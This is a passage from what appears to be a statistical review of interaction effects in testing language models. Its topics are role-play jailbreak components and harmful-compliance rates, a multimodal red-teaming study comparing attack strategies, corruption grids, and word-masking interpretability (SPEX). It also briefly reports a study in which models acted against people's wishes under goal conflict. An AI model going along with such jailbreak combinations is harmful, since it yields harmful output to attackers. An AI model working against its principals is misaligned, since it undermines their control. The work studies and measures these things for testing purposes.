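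Two experimenters could therefore study the same models and disagree about whether scenario and suffix interact, with each being right about their own experiment. In the four-model data, the interaction is +35.0 points without a persona, −9.2 points with one, and about +13 points averaged over both conditions. A full description needs a three-way term for this dependence on persona, which is −9.2 − 35.0 = −44.2 points.

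Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because a rate that has reached 50 percent has less room to rise. Log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure) have no upper limit. When the three-model averages are converted to log-odds, the interaction is about +1.29 without a persona and −0.19 with one. It still disappears with the persona, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

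The sign of a three-way interaction can also depend on how it is defined. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of 27 combinations of format, persona and urgency, defines it as the result for the full combination minus the sum of the baseline and the three single-factor effects, so the interaction includes all three pair effects. In the role-play table, that sum is 35.5 percent and the actual result for the full combination is 80.2 percent, which gives a "three-way interaction" of about +45 points. Once the pair effects are removed, the three-way term is −37.5 points.

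The trigger order again depends on the tester's limit. If the tester counts more than 20 percent harmful compliance as a failure, the suffix alone is enough to cause one, so the order is 1. With a limit of 50 percent, no single component is enough but any two are, so the order is 2. With a limit of 70 percent, the order is 3. With a limit of 10 percent, the models fail without any role-play.

Chowdhury and colleagues estimated sampling error by repeatedly resampling the requests. The 95 percent intervals for the two contrasts run from 32.9 to 37.0 points without a persona and from −11.4 to −6.9 points with one, so neither includes zero. But these intervals don't account for errors in the judge's labels. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses as uncertain, including 8,001 that it had counted as harmful compliance.

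The team therefore calculated how far each contrast could move if the doubtful labels were wrong in the most damaging way. These are worst-case bounds and not sampling intervals:

| Scenario–suffix interaction | Estimate | If every "other" label may change | If uncertain labels may change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| no persona | +35.0 | +11.4 to +51.8 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| with persona | −9.2 | −41.8 to +12.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

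Real labeling errors are unlikely to all fall in the direction that most weakens a result, and almost no finding would hold under the widest bounds. Still, the evidence is stronger for the large positive interaction without a persona than for the negative one with a persona. The experiment gives good reason to think the pair effect shrinks a great deal when a persona is present, but much less reason to think it reverses.

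Wording affects the refusal rate even when all three components are present. In a separate set of runs on AdvBench, Qwen2.5 never refused when the prompt imitated an academic threat analysis, but it refused 17.3 percent of requests when the prompt imitated a historical case study. A tester who recorded only whether the persona, scenario and suffix were present would put both versions in the same cell.

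### How much the named factors leave over

A regression can estimate how much prompts differ after accounting for their named factors. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) asked 26 experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, to write 726 prompts, half text-only and half combining text with an image. The researchers sent each prompt once to each of four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus). Seventeen annotators gave 47,408 ratings of how harmful the 2,904 responses were.

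The regression predicts the log-odds of a successful attack from the model, the type of input, the attack strategy, the kind of harm requested, and the way the attacker combined text and image. It has one interaction, between model and type of input. It also has random intercepts for prompt and participant (here, the annotator), which raise or lower the log-odds for all observations that share a prompt or a participant. Their estimated variances are 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for participants.

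To compare these with the remaining noise, statisticians treat a yes-or-no outcome as a hidden continuous score that counts as "yes" when it is above zero. In a logistic regression, the noise in that score has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The share of the leftover variance that belongs to prompt identity is then

$$\frac{3.67}{3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29} = \frac{3.67}{7.39} \approx 0.50$$

Participants account for about 6 percent and the residual noise for the other 44 or 45 percent.

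A variance of 3.67 is a standard deviation of 1.92 log-odds. For GPT-4o and text-only input, the regression estimates that a typical prompt has a 19 percent chance of success. With the same named factors, a prompt one standard deviation above that has a 62 percent chance, and a prompt one standard deviation below it has a 3 percent chance. The differences between named strategies are of similar size. Role-play, the most effective of the six, is about 2.1 log-odds above the least effective, telling the model to ignore its instructions. Knowing which strategy an attacker used therefore helps a tester predict whether a particular prompt will work, but it leaves much of the uncertainty.

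The 50 percent is a share of the variance that remains after accounting for the named factors, so it doesn't measure how much those factors explain. Some of them have very large effects. Pixtral, for example, is about 4.7 log-odds more vulnerable than GPT-4o to prompts with images. The 50 percent also depends on the value of 3.29, which comes from the form of the regression, not the data. Without it, prompts account for about 90 percent of the variance in the two random intercepts.

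"Prompt identity" also covers more than wording. Two prompts in the same category of harm can ask for different things, and a model may have good reason to treat them differently. The regression leaves out interactions such as the one between strategy and kind of harm, so any effect of those combinations ends up in the prompt term. The 3.67 measures how much this particular list of named factors misses. A better list might explain some of it, so the estimate doesn't show that the rest can't be described.

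Some of it may be luck. Each model answered each prompt only once, and that answer received about 16 ratings. If a model happened to give an unusually harmful answer, all of those ratings would tend to be high, and the regression has no separate term for this. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to changes in prompts, similarly treats its own prompt component as an upper bound because run-to-run variation can be mixed into it. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt account for 10 to 34 percent of the variance in outputs. Creative writing is a different task from refusing harmful requests, but the range suggests that the effect of luck is too large to ignore.

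In another respect, the regression may understate the differences. It uses one adjustment per prompt for all four models, so it cannot represent a prompt that works well on Pixtral and badly on Claude. The prompts also came from people using familiar strategies, so we cannot infer from the variance among them what an automated search over token strings would find.

### Why small interaction terms can hide large differences

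The total variance in failure rate between prompts is the sum of the variance between cell averages and the variance within cells. Single-factor, pair and three-way effects describe only the variance between cell averages. These effects can all be small, or fit the averages perfectly, while the variance within cells remains large.

An unlisted factor can even conceal a high-order failure completely. Suppose a chatbot fails when an odd number of three conditions hold: the request is in Welsh, it is urgent, and its wording has some property that nobody has listed. In the −1/+1 coding of the parity expansion, with w for the unlisted condition, the outcome is

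$$f = \tfrac12(1 - z_1z_2w)$$

If half of the prompts in every cell have the property, w averages to zero and every cell has a failure rate of 50 percent. An experimenter who varies language and tone will find no single-factor effects and no interaction. But the outcome of each prompt is completely determined, and a tester who had listed the property would find a trigger order of 3.

A rare property is even harder to detect. If one prompt in a million contains a string that always breaks the model, the string adds at most one millionth to the average failure rate. No ordinary factorial experiment could detect so small an effect, but an attacker who has the string can put it in every prompt.

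Running more prompts does not help with this, because averaging removes the differences between them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes how variation from test items, prompt variants and repeated runs shrinks when a study averages over more of them. The estimate of the average becomes more precise, but the individual prompts still differ as much as before. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) audits how models treat people with different combinations of attributes, and measures an interaction by how far the average for a combination lies from an additive model's prediction. If a model treats two people with the same combination in opposite ways, the effects could cancel out in that average.

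High-order terms can also look small because nobody fitted them. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of five on-off factors: one for the model's standing instructions and four for manipulative styles of speech, such as insults or demands for obedience. They measured whether six models would accept a user's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The regression includes nine of the 31 possible effects: the five single-factor effects and the four pairs that combine the instructions with a style. Those pair terms were close to zero for three open Qwen3 models, and An and colleagues describe the behavior as nearly additive. But the regression has no terms for pairs of styles or for combinations of three or more factors, so the finding covers only four of the ten possible pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had clear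 interactions even among those four.

Other regressions have no interaction terms. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 factors independently in 11 simulated settings and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models to find out what leads models to act against people's wishes. Its regression adds up 12 single-factor effects, which is a reasonable way to estimate average influence but can't detect an interaction. The results suggest that at least one exists. A conflict between the model's goal and the user's had an especially large effect on recent Claude models in one setting, where the model had to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Without the conflict, those models almost never failed to send it. The effect of conflict therefore depends on the setting, and a single coefficient for all settings averages over that difference.

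Järviniemi and colleagues also had to adjust their settings before studying the behavior, because the first versions typically produced no cases of it. They tried each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of factors to avoid tuning a setting to one combination and then mistaking the result for a factor's effect. But they still chose the settings to produce failures, and the factors could have different effects in other settings.

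Large differences between prompts can create false interactions as well as hide real ones. Suppose a tester estimates the interaction between two on-off factors using n unrelated prompts in each of the four cells. If prompts vary as much as Van Doren and Ford found, the standard error from prompt differences alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 3.67}{n}} \approx \frac{3.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

in log-odds. With one prompt per cell it is 3.8, about three times the scenario–suffix interaction of 1.29 that role-play produced without a persona. The tester would need about 35 prompts per cell before an interaction of that size was twice its standard error.

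Chowdhury and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing the same requests in all eight combinations. If a request is simply easier or harder for an attacker, that difference cancels when the combinations are compared. The cancellation fails if a component works on only some requests, and an average over 457 requests does not show which ones.

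## Complete test grids and what smaller test sets missed

A tester who has run every cell of a grid can check a smaller test set without running new queries or assuming anything about the interaction order. The tester looks up the recorded results for the cells in the smaller set, sees whether that set would have passed, and counts the failures it would have missed in the rest of the grid.

Wan and Wang built M3-Test from 1,500 questions about images, drawn from three public collections. They applied five types of damage to the images (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness changes and contrast changes) and five to the text (typing slips, hits on a neighboring key, character mix-ups typical of scanning software, stray spacing and punctuation, and random capitals), each at four strengths. Each question has one clean version, 20 with only the image changed, 20 with only the text changed,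 and 20 × 20 = 400 with both changed. Four open models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL) answered all 441 versions of every question, producing 2,646,000 answers.

The joint versions use the same damaged images and edited questions as the single-channel versions, so every joint failure can be compared with the results for each change alone. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question contained scanning errors, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were present.

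Wan and Wang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in the clean version and in all 40 single-channel versions. They call a question affected if the model fails at least one of its 400 joint versions. A smaller test set for finding such questions could include each of the 25 pairs of damage types only at full strength, or each pair at equal strengths on both sides, which takes 100 tests. The last two columns give the share of questions that passed each smaller set but failed elsewhere in the grid.

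| Model | Questions kept | Joint answers wrong (%) | Questions affected (%) | Missed after 25 strongest pass (%) | Missed after 100 equal-strength pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05 | 61.4 | 42.3 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30 | 21.3 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51 | 28.7 | 14.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42 | 25.8 | 11.4 | 7.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL failed only 1,111 of 216,000 joint versions, about half a percent, but these failures affected 155 of its 540 questions, more than a quarter. Such a low rate can affect this many questions because each question has 400 joint versions. The failures were still clustered, since about 87 percent of the questions would have had at least one if the failures had been distributed at random.

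Testing only the 25 strongest combinations found 92 of those 155 questions. The other 63 were accepted along with 385 unaffected ones, so 14.1 percent of the 448 accepted questions still had a failure. Many of these failures were at combinations close to the tested ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, image damage at strength 4 with text damage at strength 3 exposed more than half of the missed questions.

### Rerunning and regrading the failures

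The models always chose their most probable next token, which should make their answers repeatable, but some answers still varied. Some edits leave a question unchanged, so the grid contains many exact duplicates. Qwen2.5-VL gave differing answers in 2,997 of 37,842 groups of duplicates.

Wan and Wang therefore reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models and an equal number of passing joint versions of the same questions. About 90 percent of the failures recurred, while 0.3 percent of the passes became failures for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6 percent for Qwen3-VL. Qwen2.5-VL repeated at least one failure on 151 of its 155 affected questions, and Qwen3-VL did so on 161 of 170.

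This is good evidence that most of the recorded failures are real, but weaker evidence that the unaffected questions are safe. Passes turned into failures at about the same rate as the joint failure rate, and each question has 400 joint versions. The rerun passes came from affected questions, which are probably more fragile than the others, but a second run of the whole grid could still add questions to the affected group.

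Grading errors seem to matter less. A small language model judged any answer that did not exactly match a reference, checking its meaning and whether it followed the instruction to be short and direct. When Wan and Wang graded only meaning, the share missed by the 25 strongest combinations was 15.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4 percent for Qwen3-VL. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions with only one failed combination, where a single grading mistake would change the question's status, and upheld 57. If a fifth of Qwen2.5-VL's 37 such questions were graded wrongly, its affected share would fall only from 28.7 to about 27.3 percent.

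The results cover only models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and harmless changes. Two annotators checked 300 of the edited questions and found that all kept their meaning. Nobody searched for inputs that would break a model, so these figures do not show how a model would perform against an attacker. The grid is also complete only for the changes it lists. Using three types of image damage and three of text damage, instead of five of each, lowers the share of affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL to an average of 16.4 percent, so adding more types would probably reveal more affected questions.

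### Four ways to spend 25 tests

Wan and Wang also compared orders in which to run the joint tests, giving each order 25 queries per question. The table shows the percentage of affected questions that each order found.

| Model | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest first | Learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46 | 51 | 61 | 66 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40 | 55 | 68 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43 | 53 | 65 | 80 |
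| Qwen3-VL | 44 | 57 | 68 | 80 |

The strongest-first figure for Qwen2.5-VL is higher than 92 out of 155 because this comparison skips duplicate inputs and uses the saved queries to test the next-strongest combinations.

The pairwise figures are averages over 64 arrays, and strongest-first beat even the best array for every model. The 25 full-strength combinations don't have even 1-way coverage, since they never include strengths 1 to 3. They rely instead on a good guess about where failures are likely. In ordinary software, Qin and colleagues found that the share of value combinations a test suite covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it detects, based on 295,624 suites for eight open-source projects. Coverage may also help in M3-Test, because the pairwise arrays did better than random selection. But strongest-first tests replaced any duplicates in an array, which may account for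 part of the arrays' lead over random selection.

Wan and Wang created the learned order by ranking the 400 combinations by how often each broke the other three models on a separate set of images. After ten queries, this order found about 70 percent of the affected questions for the Qwen models, compared with about 30 percent for strongest-first. The order for each Qwen model was based partly on results from the other Qwen model, which might have made prediction easier. But LLaVA, which has no related model in the study, also gained 11 points over strongest-first. The gain for BLIP-2 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

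The learned order saves queries only if someone has already run the other models' grids, which takes more than 300,000 queries. Testers can use it to choose which combinations to try first, but not to determine which questions are safe. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions, and Qwen3-VL, though more accurate overall, did so for only 307 of those 385. Whether failures found by an attacker's search carry over between models is a separate question.

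### "Pairwise" with two factors or four

The pairwise arrays in this comparison use four factors: image damage type, image damage strength, text damage type, and text damage strength. Pairwise coverage then takes 25 tests, one for each pair of image and text damage types. A tester could equally use two factors, "image variant" and "text variant", with 20 damaged levels each. Pairwise coverage would then require all 400 joint tests and could not miss any failure in the grid.

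On the question whose answer changed from "Black" to "Brown", Qwen2.5-VL failed in four of the 400 joint versions, all of which combined blur with scanning errors. With two factors, image and text, these failures have trigger order 2, because one image variant and one text variant are enough to cause them.

With four factors, the trigger order is at least 3. Blur and scanning errors alone don't guarantee a failure, because the model passed when both were at full strength. Any other pair of settings leaves at least one type of damage unspecified, and the model passed with every other type. Pairwise coverage therefore doesn't guarantee finding this failure. An array of 25 tests includes only one of the 16 strength combinations for blur and scanning errors. Four of the 16 fail, so the array has roughly a one-in-four chance of finding the failure.

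The same choice matters for ordinary programs, where testers also have to sort input values into levels. Baumann, Koroglu and Wotawa (2024), in *On the Impact of Input Models on the Fault Detection Capabilities*, studied this with mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch. They found that the way testers simplified the inputs notably affected how many faults a combinatorial suite detected, and they argue that testers could catch more faults with a better input model, without adding tests.

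### One typo per cell

For each question, Wan and Wang generated only one version of each type of damage at each strength. They also generated each strength separately, so the typing slips at strength 4 can fall on different words from those at strength 3, and an image can get brighter at one strength and darker at the next. If a model fails at strength 3 and passes at strength 4, that doesn't necessarily show that milder damage is worse, because the milder version may have hit a more important word.

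For example, BLIP-2 correctly said that a mouse pad was on the left, but said it was in the middle when the image was lightly compressed and "side" was mistyped as "sode" in the question. The tester would record this as a failure of "JPEG compression, strength 1, with keyboard slips, strength 1". But the same settings could have produced "sife", or a typo in another word, and the grid doesn't show whether BLIP-2 would have failed those versions.

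Some cells did not contain the change named in their label. In short questions, the editing program sometimes picked no word to alter, so a test labeled "typing slips, strength 1" might contain none. Only 384,069 of each model's 661,500 inputs were distinct. A tester who counted coverage by label would therefore include levels that were never tested. To check their main result against this problem, Wan and Wang counted only failures in which both the image and the text had changed, and each model's set of affected questions stayed the same.

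The type and strength of the damage still help predict failures. The learned order worked on new images with newly generated damage, so some combinations must be riskier on average, even if any one failure depends on a specific mistake.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, ran a complete grid of tests on nine language models. They asked the models to write documents in Markdown, a notation that marks the start and end of a block of code with a line of three or more backticks. The grid combines three instructions about wrapping the whole answer in such a block with four kinds of content. Each of the 12 cells has 180 prompts, covering 15 tasks in each of 12 programming languages and file formats. When the prompt told a model to wrap its answer, the block structure broke on all 180 prompts in many cells, mainly because the inner and outer blocks used the same marker. Such consistent failure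 is clearly due to the level being tested, not the wording of one prompt.

### Close variants in newer models

The models in M3-Test are small, but the strongest current models can also pass one version of a question and fail another. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

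The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the benchmark.

Some drop is unavoidable when a model has to be right several times. A model with a 97 percent chance of success on each of four independent tries will succeed on all four only 89 percent of the time. The stricter score also mixes random variation between runs with real differences between variants, so it can't measure within-cell variation alone. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores don't describe easy questions in general. They still show that,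 even for the best current models, a correct answer to one version of a question is weak evidence that the model will answer the other versions in its family correctly.

### Predicting the cells that nobody ran

A joint failure that neither change causes alone has trigger order 2, but the effects of the two changes may simply add up. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, separated these cases by running four matched inputs for each joint failure: the original, the image change alone, the text change alone, and both together. For models that expose their scores, they measured the margin by which a model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one it eventually gave. If the two effects add up, then

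$$\text{joint margin} = \text{margin with image change} + \text{margin with text change} - \text{original margin}$$

Suppose the original margin is 3 and each of two changes alone lowers it to 1. The model passes both single-change tests, but if their effects add, the joint margin is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The model then fails when the changes are combined, even though there is no interaction in the statistical sense.

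This sum predicted 83.5 percent of the 84,768 joint failures with usable scores, and the other 16.5 percent needed an interaction to explain them. A tester who could see the scores from the single-change tests and knew which wrong answer to look for could therefore have anticipated most of these failures, but one who saw only whether each test passed could not. The study also tested some larger and commercial models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, which had 20 to 29 percent fewer joint failures than the 8-billion-parameter version.

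Two changes that are harmless on their own can also alter the correct answer when combined. This happened in 8.3 percent of the cases that Duan and colleagues first flagged as possible joint failures. Checking each change separately would not have revealed it, and a tester who assumed the correct answer stayed the same would have counted a correct response as a failure.

*TestifAI* uses complete grids to test whether low-order results predict average accuracy in the other cells. The study covers four image tasks and one text task, in which the language model RoBERTa decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The grid has 216 cells, which combine three types of change at six strengths each, including zero. The method runs only the 91 cells with at most two changes, trains a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) on the results, and predicts accuracy in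 the 125 cells with three changes.

The forest's estimates of average accuracy had an aggregate error below 7 percent and took 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs than the full grid. Where all three changes were at strength 3 or more, the largest error for any task was about 11 percentage points. The team had chosen the forest's settings using some real three-change results, so the predictions were not entirely blind. Still, training on cells with few changes worked better than training on the same number of random cells, which suggests that low-order tests are especially informative about averages.

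On the questions kept in M3-Test, Qwen2.5-VL got 99.5 percent of the joint versions right, but it failed at least one version of more than a quarter of the questions. A prediction of its average accuracy could therefore be within one percentage point and still not show how many questions were affected.

The method in *TestifAI* can also misestimate accuracy when three or more changes interact in ways that single changes and pairs don't predict. Running a modest number of three-change cells reduces this error. The method does not apply to attacks guided by a model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the output, because these attacks have no meaningful levels from which to build a grid.

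## Effects measured by masking words in ordinary prompts

Garn and colleagues treated each word of a question as a factor and its synonyms as the levels. Masking simplifies this by giving each word only two levels, present or replaced by a placeholder, so a prompt of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions. The model's score on those versions can be written as the product expansion or the parity expansion.

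If low interaction order is a property of models, masking is the best way to show it. The factors are words chosen by whoever wrote the prompt, so a tester can't pick them to make a failure look simple. Masking also allows predictions to be tested, since a low-order formula fitted to some masks should predict the model's score on others.

In *SPEX* (2025), Kang, Butler and colleagues show how to measure interactions between words by masking them, for inputs of up to about 1,000 words. Their running example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A method that scores words one at a time gives "never" and "fails" separate scores for their contribution to the positive tone and doesn't measure the effect they have as a pair.

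### How SPEX finds a few terms among 2ⁿ

SPEX needs a number for each masked prompt. If the model classifies film reviews, the number is its score for "positive". If the model writes an answer, the number measures how probable its original answer is when some of the text is hidden.

A 100-word prompt has 2¹⁰⁰ terms in its parity expansion, too many to estimate one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves few words.

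1. It draws eight random sets of words and makes a mask from each of the 256 ways of choosing among them. A word is present in a mask if it belongs to an odd number of the chosen sets.
2. It queries the model on the 256 masked prompts and applies the parity transform to the scores. This gives 256 sums, each of which lumps together many terms of the full expansion. Since large terms are rare, many of the sums contain only one.
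3. To learn which words that term involves, it repeats the 256 queries with a fixed set of words flipped, so that present words become masked and masked words present. A term changes sign if it involves an odd number of the flipped words. The term for "never" and "fails" changes sign when "never" alone is flipped, but not when both are.
4. It subtracts each term it has identified from the other sums that contain it, which may leave another large term on its own. It continues until it can identify no more.

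Flipping one word at a time would take n repeats for a prompt of n words. SPEX instead takes its flips from an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to restore garbled transmissions, so the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of n. For a prompt of 93 to 215 words, 40 flips are enough. The whole procedure runs three times with different random sets, for a total of 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 queries.

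The recovered terms add up to a formula $\hat f$ that predicts the model's score $f$ for any mask. Kang and colleagues tested it on 10,000 random masks per prompt, each keeping about half of the words, and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\hat f - f)^2}{\sum (f - \bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average score. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the formula does no better than always guessing the average.

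### How low the order was

The team had DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge sentiment, classify 160 film reviews as positive or negative. They also had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer draws on several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, where it requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. The factors were words for the reviews and DROP, and whole sentences for HotpotQA.

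For short inputs, Kang and colleagues could also fit regressions containing every term up to a given order. Average R² rose with the order:

| Inputs | Single factors | Up to pairs | Up to threes | Up to fours | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | | 0.97 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
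| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | | 0.67 |

The reviews clearly show low effect order. Adding pairs of words explains about three quarters of the variance that single words leave unexplained, and for the shortest reviews, terms of up to four words explain nearly all of the rest. The pattern is less clear for the HotpotQA questions, where terms of up to four sentences still leave 16 percent of the variance unexplained.

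Kang and colleagues report that the important terms usually involve fewer than five inputs, so they set SPEX's error-correcting code to a strength of five. This setting also roughly caps the order of the terms SPEX can identify, so its failure to find larger terms is weak evidence that they are absent. The regressions in the table are better evidence because they don't use the code. R² is also better evidence because it would fall if larger terms accounted for much of the variance.

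R² falls from 0.93 for reviews of 32 to 63 words to 0.71 for those above 1,000, and on DROP it lies between 0.48 and 0.67. The unexplained variance could come from high-order terms or from small low-order terms too numerous for SPEX to pick out, and R² can't distinguish between them.

The measured order also still depends on what counts as a factor. Every HotpotQA question in the study can be answered from at most three sentences, and for one input of 128 sentences, SPEX's most important three-way term consisted of exactly the three that human annotators had marked. With words as factors, the same dependence would involve at least one word from each sentence, and probably several. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, adds that the annotators marked only a set of text, not how its parts combine. The match is therefore good evidence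 that SPEX found the relevant sentences, but weaker evidence that it found how they combine.

### Four words in a trolley problem

In one of the team's examples, GPT-4o mini fails on a modified version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma. The trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might only strain the reader's muscles. The model should agree that "You should not pull the lever", but it disagreed 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a four-way term, combining both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", that pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

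*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is impressive because the masking involved no synonyms, yet the four-way term still pointed to an edit that worked.

The effect order is 4, but this does not establish the trigger order, which is unknown until somebody tests the smaller sets of words. If the model failed only when all four words were present, replacing "trolley" would have stopped the failure. The model still failed after that change, so some smaller or different set of words must be enough. "Pulling" and "lever" may be enough by themselves, or the words may partly substitute for one another.

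### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries per prompt is a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using the fact that when a term is large, the terms formed by dropping one of its inputs are usually large too. For each of the largest terms, the share of terms formed this way that were also among the largest averaged above 80 percent, for both film reviews and captioned images.

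ProxySPEX queries the model on ordinary random masks and fits the results with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before. Such trees pick up nested terms easily because each split adds one more input to the combination already used on that branch. ProxySPEX then converts the fitted trees exactly into a parity expansion. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full expansion, even for reviews of 256 to 512 words.

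In the parity expansion, "both" and "at least one" rules have single-word terms alongside the pair term, while an "exactly one" rule has only the pair term. Frequent nesting therefore suggests that words in ordinary text mostly combine in the first two ways and rarely by parity-like rules.

Two things limit that inference. First, the team measured nesting on a small sample of inputs, after running SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9, so the figure describes cases that a short list of terms already fitted well. Second, the trees are poor at finding terms that are not nested. They were less accurate when Butler and colleagues ran a simulation with ten random five-way terms and no smaller ones. A model with such terms would be hard to describe with ProxySPEX, though the low R² would show that the fit was poor.

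### The same question in capital letters

SPEX and ProxySPEX explain one prompt at a time. If the order of a model's word interactions is to help a tester, the interactions should survive small changes to the rest of the prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, checked whether they do in 50 open models from six families. (This is a different team from the Qin and colleagues who measured coverage in open-source software.)

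The prompts were multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. The factors were the words of the question and its options, while the surrounding template stayed fixed as background. The five templates differed only in details that don't change what the question means, such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)".

The score is the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. For a set of words S, the AND interaction $I_S$ is the coefficient of S in the product expansion of that score, with the fully masked question as the baseline. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green hand" means a beginner. With all other words masked, the interaction of "green" and "hand" is the score with both visible, minus the score with only "green", minus the score with only "hand", plus the score with neither.

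The method also uses OR interactions, which contribute when at least one word in a set is visible. An OR interaction expresses this rule in one term, while the product expansion needs many correcting terms. An optimization step splits the score between the AND and OR parts to minimize the total size of the interactions.

The question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs" has nine words and four one-word options, which makes 13 factors. Qin and colleagues evaluated all 8,192 masked versions of such a question and obtained 16,384 interactions. They cite a theorem that the interactions always add up to the model's exact score on every masked version. The same identity holds for any table of 8,192 numbers, including random ones, so it is weaker support than they suggest when they treat it as a guarantee that the interactions reflect the model's reasoning. Their better evidence is that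 the largest 3 to 5 percent of the interactions nearly reproduce the scores.

To measure sensitivity, the team rescaled the interactions so that the largest had size 1, and called an interaction salient if its size was above 0.1. For each interaction that was salient under at least one of two templates, they calculated

$$\frac{|I_S - \hat I_S|}{\tfrac12\left(|I_S| + |\hat I_S|\right)}$$

with $I_S$ from one template and $\hat I_S$ from the other. The average over interactions, pairs of templates and questions is the model's Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity, or IPS. An interaction that stays the same scores 0, one that doubles scores 0.67, and one that changes sign scores 2, the maximum. In one example, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" moved from 0.62 to 0.61, which gives about 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which gives 2.

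The 50 models had IPS values from 1.27 to 1.75, so the typical salient interaction changed a great deal. When the new template changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign. Another 43 to 47 percent kept their sign but more than doubled or fell to less than half their original size. Only 3 to 7 percent were stable. When the answer stayed the same, a larger share were stable, but most were still unstable.

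A reversal rate of one half is what chance would produce if the effects under the two templates were unrelated. The rate also includes both interactions that became clearly opposite and interactions that nearly vanished but changed sign, such as "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs", which landed just below zero. Many of the reversals may be of the second kind. That would be a smaller change than an inversion of the model's reasoning, but a tester still couldn't predict the effects under the second template from those under the first.

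### Are high-order terms unstable or only noisy?

Qin and colleagues sorted the interactions by size. Those involving up to a third of the words were the most stable, and those involving more than two thirds were the least stable. For the question about eggs, "low-order" means up to four words and "high-order" means nine or more. The low-order group therefore covers nearly the whole range of sizes that SPEX can identify, and the least stable interactions are far outside that range.

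Accumulated noise might explain part of the gradient. An AND interaction of m words adds and subtracts 2ᵐ scores. If the noise in each score is independent, the variances add up, as *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) derives. A pair combines four scores, so its noise has twice the standard deviation of the noise in a single score, and a ten-word interaction combines 1,024, so its noise has 32 times the standard deviation. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) added noise to a network's inputs and found roughly this exponential growth. Kang and colleagues chose the parity expansion partly to avoid this problem.

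*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) disputes that noise is the explanation. It argues that an interaction's signal also grows with its order, and reports that the median ratio of noise to signal was about the same at every order. On that evidence, high-order interactions really are less stable. But the experiment used small random disturbances of the input, and a change of template may affect the 2ᵐ scores differently.

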